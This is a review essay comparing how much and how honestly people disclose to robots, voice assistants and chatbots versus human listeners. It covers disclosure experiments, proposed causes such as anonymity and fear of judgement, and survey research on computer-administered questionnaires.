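People may talk more to a person they can see than to a machine. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments at the University of Glasgow. Each participant answered questions from three partners in random order: a man, a small humanoid robot (NAO), and a Google Nest Mini speaker acting as a voice assistant. Because everyone talked to all three, a few especially talkative participants couldn't skew the result towards one partner.

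In the first experiment, students answered questions about assessment, money and balancing university with the rest of life. The later ones covered work, friends, relationships and spare time, and the third added physical and mental health. All three partners kept to the same script, and the man stayed silent while participants answered. The table gives the average number of words per answer.

| Experiment | Participants | To the man | To the robot | To the voice assistant |
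|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

In the second experiment, people said almost twice as much to the man as to either machine, and in the third, about 50% more. They also said more to him in the first, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants thought the robot was much more capable of sensing and feeling than the speaker, but they didn't say more to it.

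Participants were only partly aware of these differences. In the third experiment, they rated their own disclosure at 3.6 out of 7 to the man, 3.3 to the robot and 3.0 to the voice assistant, which broadly fits the word counts. In the second experiment, they thought they had told the robot nearly as much as the man (3.9 against 4.1, not a significant difference), but they had said only about half as many words to it. A researcher who had only the questionnaire from that experiment would have concluded that people disclose as much to robots as to other people.

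The participants believed that both machines worked by themselves and that the experimenters weren't actively listening to what they told the machines. Only the man was openly listening. If a human audience always made people guarded, as it did at USC, the participants should have said least to him. Perhaps the effect depends on whether people can see who is listening. The stranger watching Ellie's interviews was out of sight, while the man in Glasgow looked at the participants and nodded as they spoke.

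However, the same man was the human partner in all three experiments and also ran both machines from outside the room. The results therefore compare the machines with one man, who may have been unusually easy to talk to. Most participants had never met a robot before, and they might have given longer answers once the novelty wore off. People may also have learned from ordinary voice assistants to keep their answers short.

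Longer answers aren't necessarily more intimate. In *Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics Across Human, Robotic, and Disembodied Conversational Partners*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) analyzed what people said in three experiments with the same kinds of partner, apparently the Glasgow experiments. They used software to represent the meaning of each answer as numbers, grouped similar answers into themes, and checked whether the themes depended on the listener. The themes did not differ significantly between partners, and people also expressed themselves in much the same way to all three.

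So participants probably didn't use the extra words to raise more private subjects with the man. But the script largely decided the subjects, since a student asked about money will talk about money to a man, a robot or a loudspeaker. The analysis also doesn't measure depth directly, because "I worry about my debts" and "I stole from my sister to pay my debts" could easily fall under the same theme.

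### One partner, two labels

A man and a loudspeaker differ in a hundred ways, so some experimenters keep the partner the same and change only the label.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 334 students in Germany between March and June 2024. The students wrote answers to eight personal questions about topics such as their most treasured memory and what they valued most in a friendship. After each answer, they read their partner's reply to the same question. They believed the partner was replying live, but the researchers had collected all the replies in advance. Some came from real students and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model that the team had asked to invent six students and answer for them. The researchers told half the participants that their partner was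 human and the other half that it was an AI, and they used both labels with both kinds of replies.

Participants who thought they were writing to an AI wrote 182 words on average, 8 percent fewer than the 198 for those who thought they were writing to a human. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the two groups had almost identical self-disclosure scores (34.1 to one decimal place), which software calculates by counting words about oneself, emotions and social life as a share of the total. If the score is read as a simple percentage, the AI group used about 62 such words and the other group about 68.

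The software can't measure how private a sentence is. "I love my friends" contains a higher proportion of the words it counts than "I wish that I had never had children". So the result shows that the AI label slightly reduced the amount of disclosure, but it is only weak evidence about how deep the disclosure was.

The team also tested the effect of the text itself, with the label held constant. Among 164 students who thought their partner was human, those who read PaLM 2's replies scored slightly higher for self-disclosure than those who read real students' replies (34.8 against 33.3), and wrote equally long answers. The students PaLM 2 invented had also revealed more about themselves than the real students had. The difference in participants' scores is only just significant (p = 0.049) and the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, people write a little less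 when a partner is labelled as AI, but AI-written replies make their answers a little more personal. With real, truthfully labelled partners, the two effects might cancel out.

A smaller experiment also found that people write less to a partner with a machine's name. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots that followed the same script, introducing one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Both chatbots asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

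Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. If they were right and still wrote more, a human name and a friendly introduction may matter even when people don't believe them. But everyone met both Sam and D12, so participants could instead have guessed what the researchers were comparing and behaved accordingly. With only 22 people, it is hard to know how to explain the result. Laban told Dolan that the effects were not dramatic.

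People wrote less to D12 than to Sam but expressed stronger emotion, both positive and negative, so which of the two drew more disclosure depends on the measure. The difference in emotion may come from how it was calculated. If the software measures emotional words as a proportion of the answer, as it did in the Glasgow experiments, an answer with less polite padding will score as more emotional. It could also mean that people were blunter with the chatbot.

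*Digital Confessions* (Croes et al., 2024), the largest of these studies to compare intimacy directly, assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, which responded with either high or low empathy. Both groups rated their disclosures as similarly intimate. People feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. How anonymous they felt was the only factor that directly affected how intimate their disclosures were.

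*Digital Confessions* complicates the USC experiment's case for greater disclosure, which rested largely on reduced fear. People were less afraid of the chatbot's judgement but didn't report telling it anything more intimate. Feeling safe may be necessary for disclosure, but it evidently isn't always enough. These ratings are self-reports, though, and such ratings can differ greatly from what people said, as they did in Glasgow, where participants thought they had told a robot almost as much as a man.

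The experiment's four researchers probably collected their data in 2019 or earlier, because in February 2020 they presented a paper with almost the same title, *Your Secret is Safe with Me* (Antheunis, Croes and colleagues, 2020). The data therefore probably date from about three years before the release of ChatGPT, and people's ideas about what a chatbot can understand and who might read their messages have changed a great deal since. *Digital Confessions*, the German study and the experiment with Sam all came out after Zhou and colleagues had finished their search, so they are additional evidence that the pooled average does not include.

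### Contrast, questions or measure?

These studies differ in what the machine was compared with, what people were asked, and what counted as disclosure. Any of these differences could explain why the results conflict.

| Study | Alternative to the machine | Subjects | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Same character, with a hidden observer | Symptoms, guilt, regrets | Fear of judgement, impression management; sadness on video | Favours machine |
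| Laban and colleagues | A man in the room | Work, money, relationships, health | Words; own rating | Favours person |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Same chatbot, introduced as a man or woman called Sam | Health, work, social life, goals | Words; own rating | Favours person |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Same replies, labelled human | Memories, friendship | Words; share of personal words | Favours person in words, no difference in share |
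| Croes and colleagues | A human partner | Intimate information | Own rating of intimacy | No difference |

The human's role in each experiment explains part of the pattern. Only the USC experiment used a hidden stranger who could watch participants. In the other experiments, participants talked with the human and disclosed as much as they did to the machine, or more. People probably disclose less when a person is watching them and more when they have a person to talk to.

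The result also depends on which person the machine is compared with. In *Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), participants in four experiments on mental health screening saw a text chatbot as more judgemental than a human mental health professional. Croes and colleagues found the reverse about fear of judgement. One plausible reason for the difference is that people expect a professional to have heard worse. Some studies compare the machine with something other than a person. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared what military service members told a virtual interviewer with what they reported on an official health form. Service members may well be more open with the interviewer, but that could be because of what the military does with the form.

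If social penetration theory is right about risk, the chatbot's advantage should also grow with the sensitivity of the questions. Suppose Ines can talk to her colleague Rob or to a chatbot. Discussing her weekend plans with either carries almost no risk, so the chatbot has no advantage, and Rob may suggest somewhere good to eat. But if she wants to talk about a mistake at work that she has hidden from her manager, telling Rob could get her fired.

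The results fit this idea loosely. The study that found more disclosure to the machine covered guilt and psychological symptoms. Those that found more disclosure to the person mostly covered safer topics. Even the "deep" questions in the German study let people give flattering answers, and some topics, such as a treasured memory, were personal but not something many people would be ashamed of. *Digital Confessions* fits less well, because it covered intimate information and still found no difference.

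The Glasgow team did ask about mental health in their third experiment, and concluded that the partner affected disclosure more than the topic did. But this doesn't show whether the gap between partners shrinks or reverses when the topic is sensitive. To test that, they would have to compare people who discussed health with the man and people who discussed it with a machine. Each participant discussed each topic with only one partner, so there are about 20 people for each combination. Kleinert and colleagues compared small talk with deep talk, but only among people who thought their partner was human. When they varied the label, they used only the deep questions. None of these studies reports whether a machine label has a different effect on sensitive questions than on ordinary ones.

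The results vary most clearly with what was measured. All three teams that counted words found that people used more of them with a person, and the difference was significant in all but the first Glasgow experiment. The measures closest to depth, such as ratings of intimacy, the share of personal words and the themes of the answers, mostly show no difference. The machine does best on how safe people feel. These findings are compatible, because someone could feel more at ease with a program, write it shorter messages because there is no one to be polite to, and reveal secrets as deep as those they would tell a person.

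But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference in results, because the three explanations overlap. The experiment with the hidden observer also asked the hardest questions, and it measured fear instead of words. Because the USC team didn't count words, we don't know whether people said more to the automatic Ellie. None of these teams counted how many damaging facts people admitted, which is the measure most likely to favor a machine. Research on computer-administered questionnaires does count such admissions, although it compares forms and interviews more often than conversations.

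The better evidence suggests that people disclose slightly more to a person than to a machine when the person is visible or has a human name. The difference was large only in Glasgow, with one man. The depth of disclosure does not reliably differ. The claim that people tell machines more is best supported in a narrower form, that people are less guarded when they think nobody is watching. A chatbot will not make users less guarded if they suspect that the company's staff read the conversations.

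An experiment to separate the explanations would use the same partner throughout, labeled human for half the participants and machine for the other half, and ask some participants ordinary questions and others embarrassing ones. The researchers would count words, and coders who didn't know the label would rate depth. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in the German study, a quarter of a standard deviation, they would need about 250 people under each label. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the label's effect on ordinary questions and its effect on embarrassing ones, they would need about 500 people in each of four groups, or 2,000 in all. That is more than four times as many as took part in the Glasgow experiments, *Digital Confessions* and the experiment with Sam combined.

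## Why do some people tell a machine what they hide from people?

Even if people disclose about as much to machines as to people on average, some tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Researchers have suggested that they fear its judgement less than a person's, feel anonymous, believe machines are discreet, can reach it at any hour, or get better questions from it. People also have reasons to hold back, such as doubting that a machine understands them. The same person can have several of these reasons at once, so it helps to have a way of weighing them.

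### Omarzu's disclosure decision model

*A Disclosure Decision Model* (Omarzu, 2000) treats self-disclosure as the result of several decisions. In this model, a person starts with one of five goals: social approval, intimacy, relief from distress, control over other people, or a clearer sense of who they are. They then decide whether disclosing something would serve that goal, and choose a listener. Finally, they estimate how useful the disclosure would be (its subjective utility) and what could go wrong (its subjective risk), such as rejection or embarrassment.

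Altman and Taylor subtracted costs from rewards to get a single outcome, whereas in Omarzu's model, utility and risk affect different dimensions of disclosure. Greater risk makes disclosure shallower, while greater utility makes it longer but narrower, presumably because people keep to the subject that matters. If a machine is a safer but less useful listener than a person, people should tell it deeper things in fewer words. The experiments in Glasgow and Germany support only the prediction of fewer words, although few of their questions were risky enough to test the prediction about depth.

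The model also highlights the choice of listener, which experimenters usually make for their participants. Suppose Ines wants to talk about a mistake she has hidden from her manager, Rob. If she wants relief from guilt, a chatbot may be enough, but if she needs Rob's help to fix the mistake, she has to tell him. She could hide one mistake from Rob and tell a chatbot, then tell only Rob about the next, without generally preferring either listener.

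Each of the five proposed causes predicts something that the others do not, although few studies separate them cleanly.

| Proposed cause | Distinctive prediction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less fear of judgement | The machine's advantage is largest for embarrassing subjects and self-conscious people | Experiments, mostly with imagined conversations |
| Anonymity and distance | A human stranger would do as well, and people guard their names more than their secrets | Users' reports, and an experiment that mixes anonymity with freedom from judgement |
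| Machine heuristic | Only people who believe that machines are discreet prefer them, even for facts that nobody is ashamed of | An experiment on credit card details |
| Constant availability | People confide more often, but no more deeply | Users' reports |
| Responsive questioning | Better questions work whether people think a human or a machine is asking | Experiments on related features, such as conversational style |

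### Less fear of judgement

Many users believe a program cannot think less of them. Zhou and Li (2024), in *The influence of communicating agent on users’ willingness to interact*, tested whether this belief makes people more willing to deal with a chatbot. In three online experiments in China, participants saw a greeting from either a chatbot or a human agent.

In one experiment, 306 people imagined buying medicine, half of them a cold remedy and half a drug to increase libido, and typed what they were looking for. Those asking for the libido drug were much more willing to interact with the chatbot than with the human (5.30 out of 7 against 4.08), and worried less about the impression they were making (4.30 against 4.99). For the cold remedy, neither difference was significant. In another experiment, 165 people imagined planning a holiday. The more self-conscious half preferred the chatbot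 (5.49 against 4.55), while the others were about equally willing to deal with either (4.30 and 4.40).

*Robots do not judge* reports the same pattern for purchases. People buying an embarrassing product felt less judged by a robot (2.77) than by a human (4.10), but using a robot made no difference when the product was less embarrassing. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* also cites a study in which socially anxious people were less tense with a robot than with a person.

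Fear of judgement explains these results better than the other causes. A chatbot is just as available and discreet when someone has a cold, yet people preferred it only when the request was embarrassing. But asking for a drug is very different from confiding in someone. Only one of the four items in Zhou and Li's measure of willingness is about disclosing information, and the others cover things like spending time with the agent. Participants also rated their worry and their willingness in the same sitting, so the ratings can't show that worry influenced willingness.

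An experiment on mental health gave a different result. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), 373 people imagined a consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same for everyone, but the questions came from a doctor in the room, a doctor on a phone screen or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. The three groups felt about equally uninhibited. Willingness to disclose was highest with the doctor in the room (4.78), lower with the doctor on the screen (4.23) and lowest with the chatbot (3.85).

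The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was not significant, but the comparison was weak because many participants with the on-screen doctor apparently didn't believe they were chatting with one. When Alsaad and colleagues asked participants whether they had chatted with a machine, this group averaged 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The clearer result is that people preferred a doctor in the room to either kind of chat.

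Omarzu's model suggests why hearing voices might differ from wanting a libido drug, although both are embarrassing. Someone buying a drug only wants the drug, and using a human assistant just means that another person knows about it. Someone who hears voices may want a diagnosis, treatment and reassurance, so telling a doctor is worth some embarrassment.

### Anonymity and distance

People also confide in strangers on trains, who can judge them but won't tell their families. If people confide in chatbots for the same reason, they would probably worry less about what the listener thinks than about whether anyone can connect the story to them.

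Some survey evidence fits the idea that anonymity matters. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* surveyed more than 1,100 people about chatbots for sexual health, and they were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that would identify them. Fear of fraud or unwanted contact might explain the difference. Fear of judgement doesn't, because a name and address are not embarrassing in themselves. The results of *Digital Confessions* also point to anonymity.

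In interviews, the two reasons are hard to tell apart. *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* quotes a transgender woman in South Africa who liked the chatbot's privacy: "I don't have to worry about people judging me for seeking help." She was worried about judgment from the people around her rather than from whoever was listening. When other users say that a chatbot doesn't judge them, they may also mean that nobody they know will find out.

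Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, recreated something like the stranger on the train. They had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation. For the other 64, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember, and their first conversation appeared above the second. One session had factual questions about subjects such as music and cooking, and the other had emotional questions about loneliness, lost relationships and difficulty making friends. The order of the sessions was random.

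When the emotional questions came first, people felt more comfortable with the Stranger chatbot than with the Familiar one (about 5.9 out of 7 against 5.2). When those questions came second, after people had known the chatbot for a day and talked with it about books and recipes, they felt about equally comfortable with both (6.0 and 5.9). In that order, they enjoyed talking to the Familiar chatbot more (5.7 against 4.8) and were more eager to continue. Ratings of honesty and the length of answers did not differ significantly in either order.

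According to social penetration theory, a companion that opens by asking about broken relationships has skipped the orientation stage, which explains why several participants found it intrusive. A stranger can ask the same question without seeming to rush a relationship, because no relationship will follow. One participant said, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info."

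However, the Stranger chatbot also said in its greeting that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of anonymity from that of the promise not to judge. Each combination of chatbot and order included only about 30 people. People's comfort also does not show how deeply they disclosed, and Cox and colleagues did not read what they wrote. The researchers did keep the messages, including those from people who had just heard that the chatbot would not remember anything.

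### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Someone who relies on it may confide in a machine even if they feel neither ashamed nor anonymous, because they assume it won't gossip or misuse their secrets. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes a test of this by S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, who had 160 people book a flight through a human or machine chat agent. When the agent asked for credit card details, people who believed strongly in the heuristic were more willing to give them to the machine than to the human. The type of agent made no difference for people without that belief.

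Fear of judgement can't explain the result, because nobody is ashamed of a credit card number. A card number also reveals almost nothing about its owner, so someone who would type one into a booking system might not tell it about a divorce. The participants only said what they intended to do. And because Sundar and Kim measured people's trust in machines instead of changing it, those who trusted machines may have differed from the rest in some other way, such as how often they shop online.

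The heuristic may depend on how impersonal the machine seems. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short overview of research on chatbots and voice assistants, cites a study in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant.

Other people have the opposite rule of thumb. One participant who talked to the Familiar chatbot suspected that its friendliness was a way of "harvesting some info", and another was uneasy because a bot could pass on what it heard. Sundar had a similar concern about the heuristic, because although a machine may have no motives of its own, the people who run it do, and they can exploit users who trust it too readily.

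### Constant availability

A chatbot is available when friends are asleep, busy or tired of the subject. This makes a conversation easier to start but gives people no particular reason to go deeper once it has started. If availability is the main reason people confide in chatbots, we would expect them to confide more often, especially at night, and to go back to a friend when one is free.

Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, suggest that round-the-clock availability helps chatbots reach people who avoid therapy because of its cost or stigma. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* (2026) lists consistent availability among the features of companion chatbots. Neither paper tested whether constant availability makes people disclose more.

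Some users say they have nobody else to confide in. *Using a Digital Parenting Intervention to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence* reports interviews with parents in South Africa and Jamaica who had received advice from a chatbot. Luniko, a 32-year-old South African, had nobody he trusted to talk to, and found it very comfortable to communicate on his phone. In social penetration theory's terms, his best alternative was poor, so even a mildly rewarding listener was worth having. His account doesn't show that the chatbot's availability at night mattered, though, since he might have been just as comfortable with one he could use only during the day. To find out, researchers could limit some users to daytime access and see whether they confide less overall or wait until morning.

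### Better questions

A good listener asks about what the speaker has just said, which shows interest and makes it easier to go on. A chatbot that does this well should draw more disclosure whether people think it is a person or a machine. The other causes all depend on people knowing or believing that the listener is a machine.

The closest evidence is about how a chatbot talks. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, showed 248 people in China a video of someone asking a chatbot about insomnia and asked them to imagine being that person. One version of the chatbot offered targeted advice, gave encouragement and warned that meditation might be boring. The other wrote lines such as "Please enter a question" and ended with "Conversation closed". People were more willing to disclose personal information to the first (5.22 out of 7, compared with 4.26).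 They also thought their information would be safer with it, although nothing in the video showed that it was.

The friendlier chatbot was also more helpful and asked a better opening question, so the result doesn't show which of the three mattered. Friendliness may not be best for every subject. Chen and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which a formal style encouraged people to disclose sensitive health information, perhaps because they expect a doctor to talk that way.

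The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a study in which people rated chatbots higher when the feedback was specific to what they had said. They gave especially low ratings to a chatbot that was presented as an expert but gave generic replies. These ratings don't show how much people disclosed, since someone can rate a chatbot highly without telling it much.

What a reply says and who people think wrote it can also have opposite effects on closeness. In two studies with 492 participants in total, Kleinert and colleagues found that AI-written replies could make people feel closer to their partner than replies from real people did, but only if they thought the partner was human. The replies were written in advance, so the studies tested how engaging the AI's answers were, not whether it could follow up on what someone had just told it.

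### Reasons to hold back

Much of what makes a machine safe to confide in also makes it less rewarding. One participant in the study by Cox and colleagues called the Familiar chatbot a good listener but did not feel especially close to it, because "its feelings and empathy are not real". Another was comfortable for the same reason, since something without real feelings "can't really judge me". A third was glad not to be a burden, a worry people often have with friends who have troubles of their own.

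Which of these reactions people have may depend on what they want from the conversation. Several participants compared the Stranger chatbot to a diary. Someone who wants to put a feeling into words hardly needs a listener who cares, but someone who wants sympathy does. In the South African interviews, one user who was not very comfortable with the chatbot complained that its replies were automated and did not relate to her emotionally. So some people may avoid talking to a machine at all because they doubt that it understands them, while others are drawn to it mainly for that reason.

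Lower trust is a separate reason to withhold information from a machine, and may have cancelled out the reduced fear of judgement in *Digital Confessions*. Alsaad and colleagues think distrust explains their results. They suggest people see medical AI as lacking accountability, and so hesitate to tell it anything serious even if they think it competent. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure trust.

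People may also make less effort for a machine, since a curt reply won't hurt it and nobody needs to entertain it. This would explain the shorter answers to machines in Glasgow and Germany. But people may also write less because they think the machine is intelligent. In the study by Cox and colleagues, people who rated chatbots as more intelligent wrote about seven fewer words for each point on a seven-point scale, even though they enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers suggest that people leave out details when they trust a listener to fill them in. If so, answers could get shorter as chatbots improve, and shorter answers would be a poor sign of reluctance.

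### Do human-like machines get more out of people?

A human face or a friendly manner might make a machine seem more trustworthy and understanding. It might also make people feel that someone is judging them. If both happen, the net effect depends on how embarrassing the question is:

Change in willingness = T − J × e

Suppose making a machine more human-like changes people's willingness to disclose by T − (J × e). T is the willingness they gain because the machine seems more trustworthy, J is the most they could lose because they feel judged, and e is how embarrassing the answer is, from 0 to 1. If T is 1 and J is 2, willingness rises by 0.8 for a question about holidays (e = 0.1) and falls by 0.8 for a question about an affair (e = 0.9). At e = 0.5, it doesn't change. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same design could help in one conversation and hurt in another.

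Two of the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues summarise support this account. Pickard and colleagues (2016) found that people more readily told negative and sensitive things to an animated interviewer, and positive, unthreatening things to a human one, with no significant difference for mildly sensitive subjects. Sah and Peng (2015) found the two effects separately on a health website. Visitors disclosed less when human-like pictures made them more aware of how they appeared to others, but more when human-like language made the site seem more sociable. *From robots to chatbots* likewise reports that people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual interface.

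Stock and colleagues got a result that is harder to reconcile with the rest. They had 178 German-speaking adults, most of them under 36, answer written questions from a chatbot. The chatbot had a stylised photo of a woman for 60 participants, a drawing of a robot for 66, and no figure for 52. Four of the questions were open: what people liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked most about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved someone. The researchers counted the words in each answer and rated its depth by signs such as shame, sensitive information and admissions of failure.

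The woman's picture drew longer and deeper answers than the robot or the blank, but only to the question about fear. If intimacy is what matters, a human face should have made people more guarded here, since the sailors of 1966 considered their greatest fears very private. But a fear of losing one's parents is intimate without being shameful. For the question about looks, where embarrassment seems more likely, the picture made no significant difference. This suggests that e should stand for embarrassment rather than depth in general. The team made many comparisons, though, and one question out of four could stand out by chance.

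People who saw the woman also claimed to have given up their seat to strangers more often than people who saw no figure. If they were trying to look good, the picture made some people both more open about their fears and keener to make a good impression. Stock and colleagues expected the picture to reduce disclosure, and suggest that it may not have done so because the picture didn't move. Moving faces that are almost human can make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley.

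Chen and colleagues varied their chatbot's appearance as well as its style, showing it as either a cartoon person or a robot. Appearance made no overall difference to how willing people were to disclose, but it did affect how much the style mattered.

| | Human-like style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon person | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

A human appearance combined with mechanical language did worst. Chen and colleagues explain that a human figure leads people to expect human conversation, so the mechanical lines disappoint them. However, the difference between the two figures was not quite significant for either language style. The experiment also can't test whether human-likeness backfires on sensitive questions, because its measure of willingness to disclose combined harmless facts, such as taste in music, with sensitive ones, such as one's longest relationship.

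In *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (2018), Sannon and colleagues asked 441 people to describe a recent stressful experience to a plain survey, a chatbot without a personality, or a chatbot with one. People told the chatbot with a personality more about money and long-running problems, but less about their home lives. They were also twice as likely to give it an answer with very little detail as they were with the other two. Perhaps people felt safer mentioning money worries than trouble at home to something that resembled a person.

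## Are people more honest with machines?

Being honest with a machine can mean admitting something embarrassing or telling the truth when you could gain by lying. Suppose Ines tells a nurse that she takes no medication, but a week later ticks the box for antidepressants on a clinic's tablet. That evening she uses her firm's expenses app to claim for a taxi she never took, which she wouldn't have dared to do in front of the accounts clerk. Survey researchers have mostly studied the first kind of honesty, and their results suggest that people are more honest with machines than with other people. Economists have mostly studied the second kind, and their results suggest the opposite.

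### Questions on a screen

Surveys about drink, drugs and sex suffer from social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Researchers have been trying to reduce it with computers since the late 1960s. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 that compared a computer form with a paper form or a face-to-face interview. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). Without six unusual studies, the average falls to 0.21.

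The computer's advantage was 0.62 over a face-to-face interview but 0.20 over a paper form. A paper form has no interviewer either, so most of the 0.62 probably comes from removing the interviewer rather than from adding the computer. The advantage was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35), such as those about mental health or crime, than for other questions (0.16).

Weisband and Kiesler suspected that novelty played a part, because people who are new to computers may feel that their answers vanish into the machine. Computers' advantage shrank, though unevenly, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and it was smaller still after that. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults did. Software also changed over the same period. Early programs often did not let people correct an answer, so some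 people may have disclosed things by accident.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 teenage boys in a national American survey to a paper questionnaire or to a computer that also played the questions aloud. The boys at the computer were at least three times as likely to report sex with another male, injecting drugs, or sex with someone who injected drugs. The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (1998) gives some of the multiples: about 4 for sex with another male, 14 for sex with an injecting drug user, and 5.5 for often or always being drunk or high during heterosexual sex. A rate 14 times higher on the computer can't have been above about 7 percent on paper and was presumably far lower, so a handful of boys could have changed that multiple a great deal.

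Most studies find much smaller differences. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 460 comparisons between computer and paper, covering 125,672 people, including those from the *Science* experiment. On average, the rate of admitted behaviour was 1.19 times as high on the computer (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.11 to 1.28). If 10 percent of people admit to something on paper, about 12 percent admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drink, tobacco and drugs. The differences were not significant for delinquency (1.14) or for being a victim of abuse or attempting suicide (1.07). Playing the questions aloud made no clear difference.

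For uncommon behaviours, a multiple of 1.19 equals about a tenth of a standard deviation, half the difference Weisband and Kiesler found between computer and paper forms. The advantage may also be limited to reports of specific acts. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, another meta-analysis, compared computer and paper versions of scales that measure personality, psychological symptoms and the habit of giving flattering answers. The average difference was 0.01. This may be because people have less reason to hide untidiness on a paper form than to hide a crime.

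### Is a higher rate a truer one?

None of these comparisons shows directly that people were more honest on the computer. The usual assumption that more admissions mean more honesty holds only if people hide embarrassing behaviour more often than they invent it. This is easier to examine as a formula:

Reported rate = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of people who have done the thing, h is the share of them who hide it, and f is the share of everyone else who falsely claim it. A computer can raise the reported rate by lowering h, which makes the answers truer, or by raising f, which makes them less true.

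Even a small rate of false admissions matters when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 boys in 1,000 have injected drugs and half of them deny it on paper, so 10 boys say yes. If all 20 admit it on a computer, the reported rate doubles. But if the same 10 still deny it, and 2 percent of the other 980 say yes as a joke or by mistake, about 30 boys say yes and the rate triples. For a common behaviour such as drinking, the same 2 percent would barely change the rate. This doesn't refute the *Science* result, since boys can joke on paper too, and false claims could explain the difference only if using a computer led to more of them. But such errors matter most for the largest relative increases.

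The same problem affects a finding that seems to support the assumption. Gnambs and Kaspar found that the computer's advantage was largest for the most sensitive behaviours, where people have most to hide. To rank sensitivity, they divided the number of people who skipped a question by the number who answered yes. Heroin use scored 0.63 and fighting 0.05. But a rare behaviour gets a high score on this index even if few people skip the question, because few say yes. Rarity could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of sensitivity.

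The assumption is weakest when the behaviour is embarrassing to one group and impressive to another. A married man may hide an affair, while a fifteen-year-old boy may invent a girlfriend. Some people also exaggerate illness or misfortune to get sympathy.

Records and biological tests can show whether some answers are true. Smoking leaves traces in saliva and blood, and Gnambs and Kaspar cite a review in which surveys put smoking rates up to 9 percentage points lower than such tests did. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that women in face-to-face interviews reported only 35 percent of the abortions performed in the United States. Both figures show that people hide a lot, but not who hid what or whether anyone made a false claim. To find out whether people answer a computer more truthfully than an interviewer, researchers need to check individual answers given to each. Kreuter, Presser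 and Tourangeau did this in a 2008 study that asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as failing a course and compared their answers with the university's files. Graduates were more accurate on the web than with a telephone interviewer, and their accuracy with a recorded voice fell in between. This is much better evidence of honesty than a higher rate of disclosure, although failing a course is a fairly mild thing to admit.

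Privacy can affect what people disclose more than whether they answer on a computer or on paper. In a 1996 experiment, *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in Minnesota answered questions about drugs, sex, crime and abuse. Those who used paper reported higher rates of most behaviours than those who used computers, and the computer users who sat closest to other pupils reported least. A neighbour can read an upright screen more easily than paper on a desk.

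### When the computer answers back

A questionnaire moves on to the next item whatever the person has said, but a chatbot can respond to the answer, for example by saying it is sorry to hear about someone's drinking. This may bring back the feeling of talking to somebody who has an opinion.

In *The Influence of Conversational Agents on Socially Desirable Responding* (2018), Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by varying how responsive a conversational agent was and whether it had a visible body. When the questions were sensitive, people gave more socially desirable answers to the more responsive agent. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (2018), members of the same team compared several agents with a face-to-face interview and an online survey. People again gave more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions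 when the agent conversed better, and giving the agent a body had a weaker effect.

Survey chatbots show a similar trade-off. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rhim and colleagues (2022) found people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. A designer who measured only the amount of disclosure would have judged that chatbot a clear success and missed the bias.

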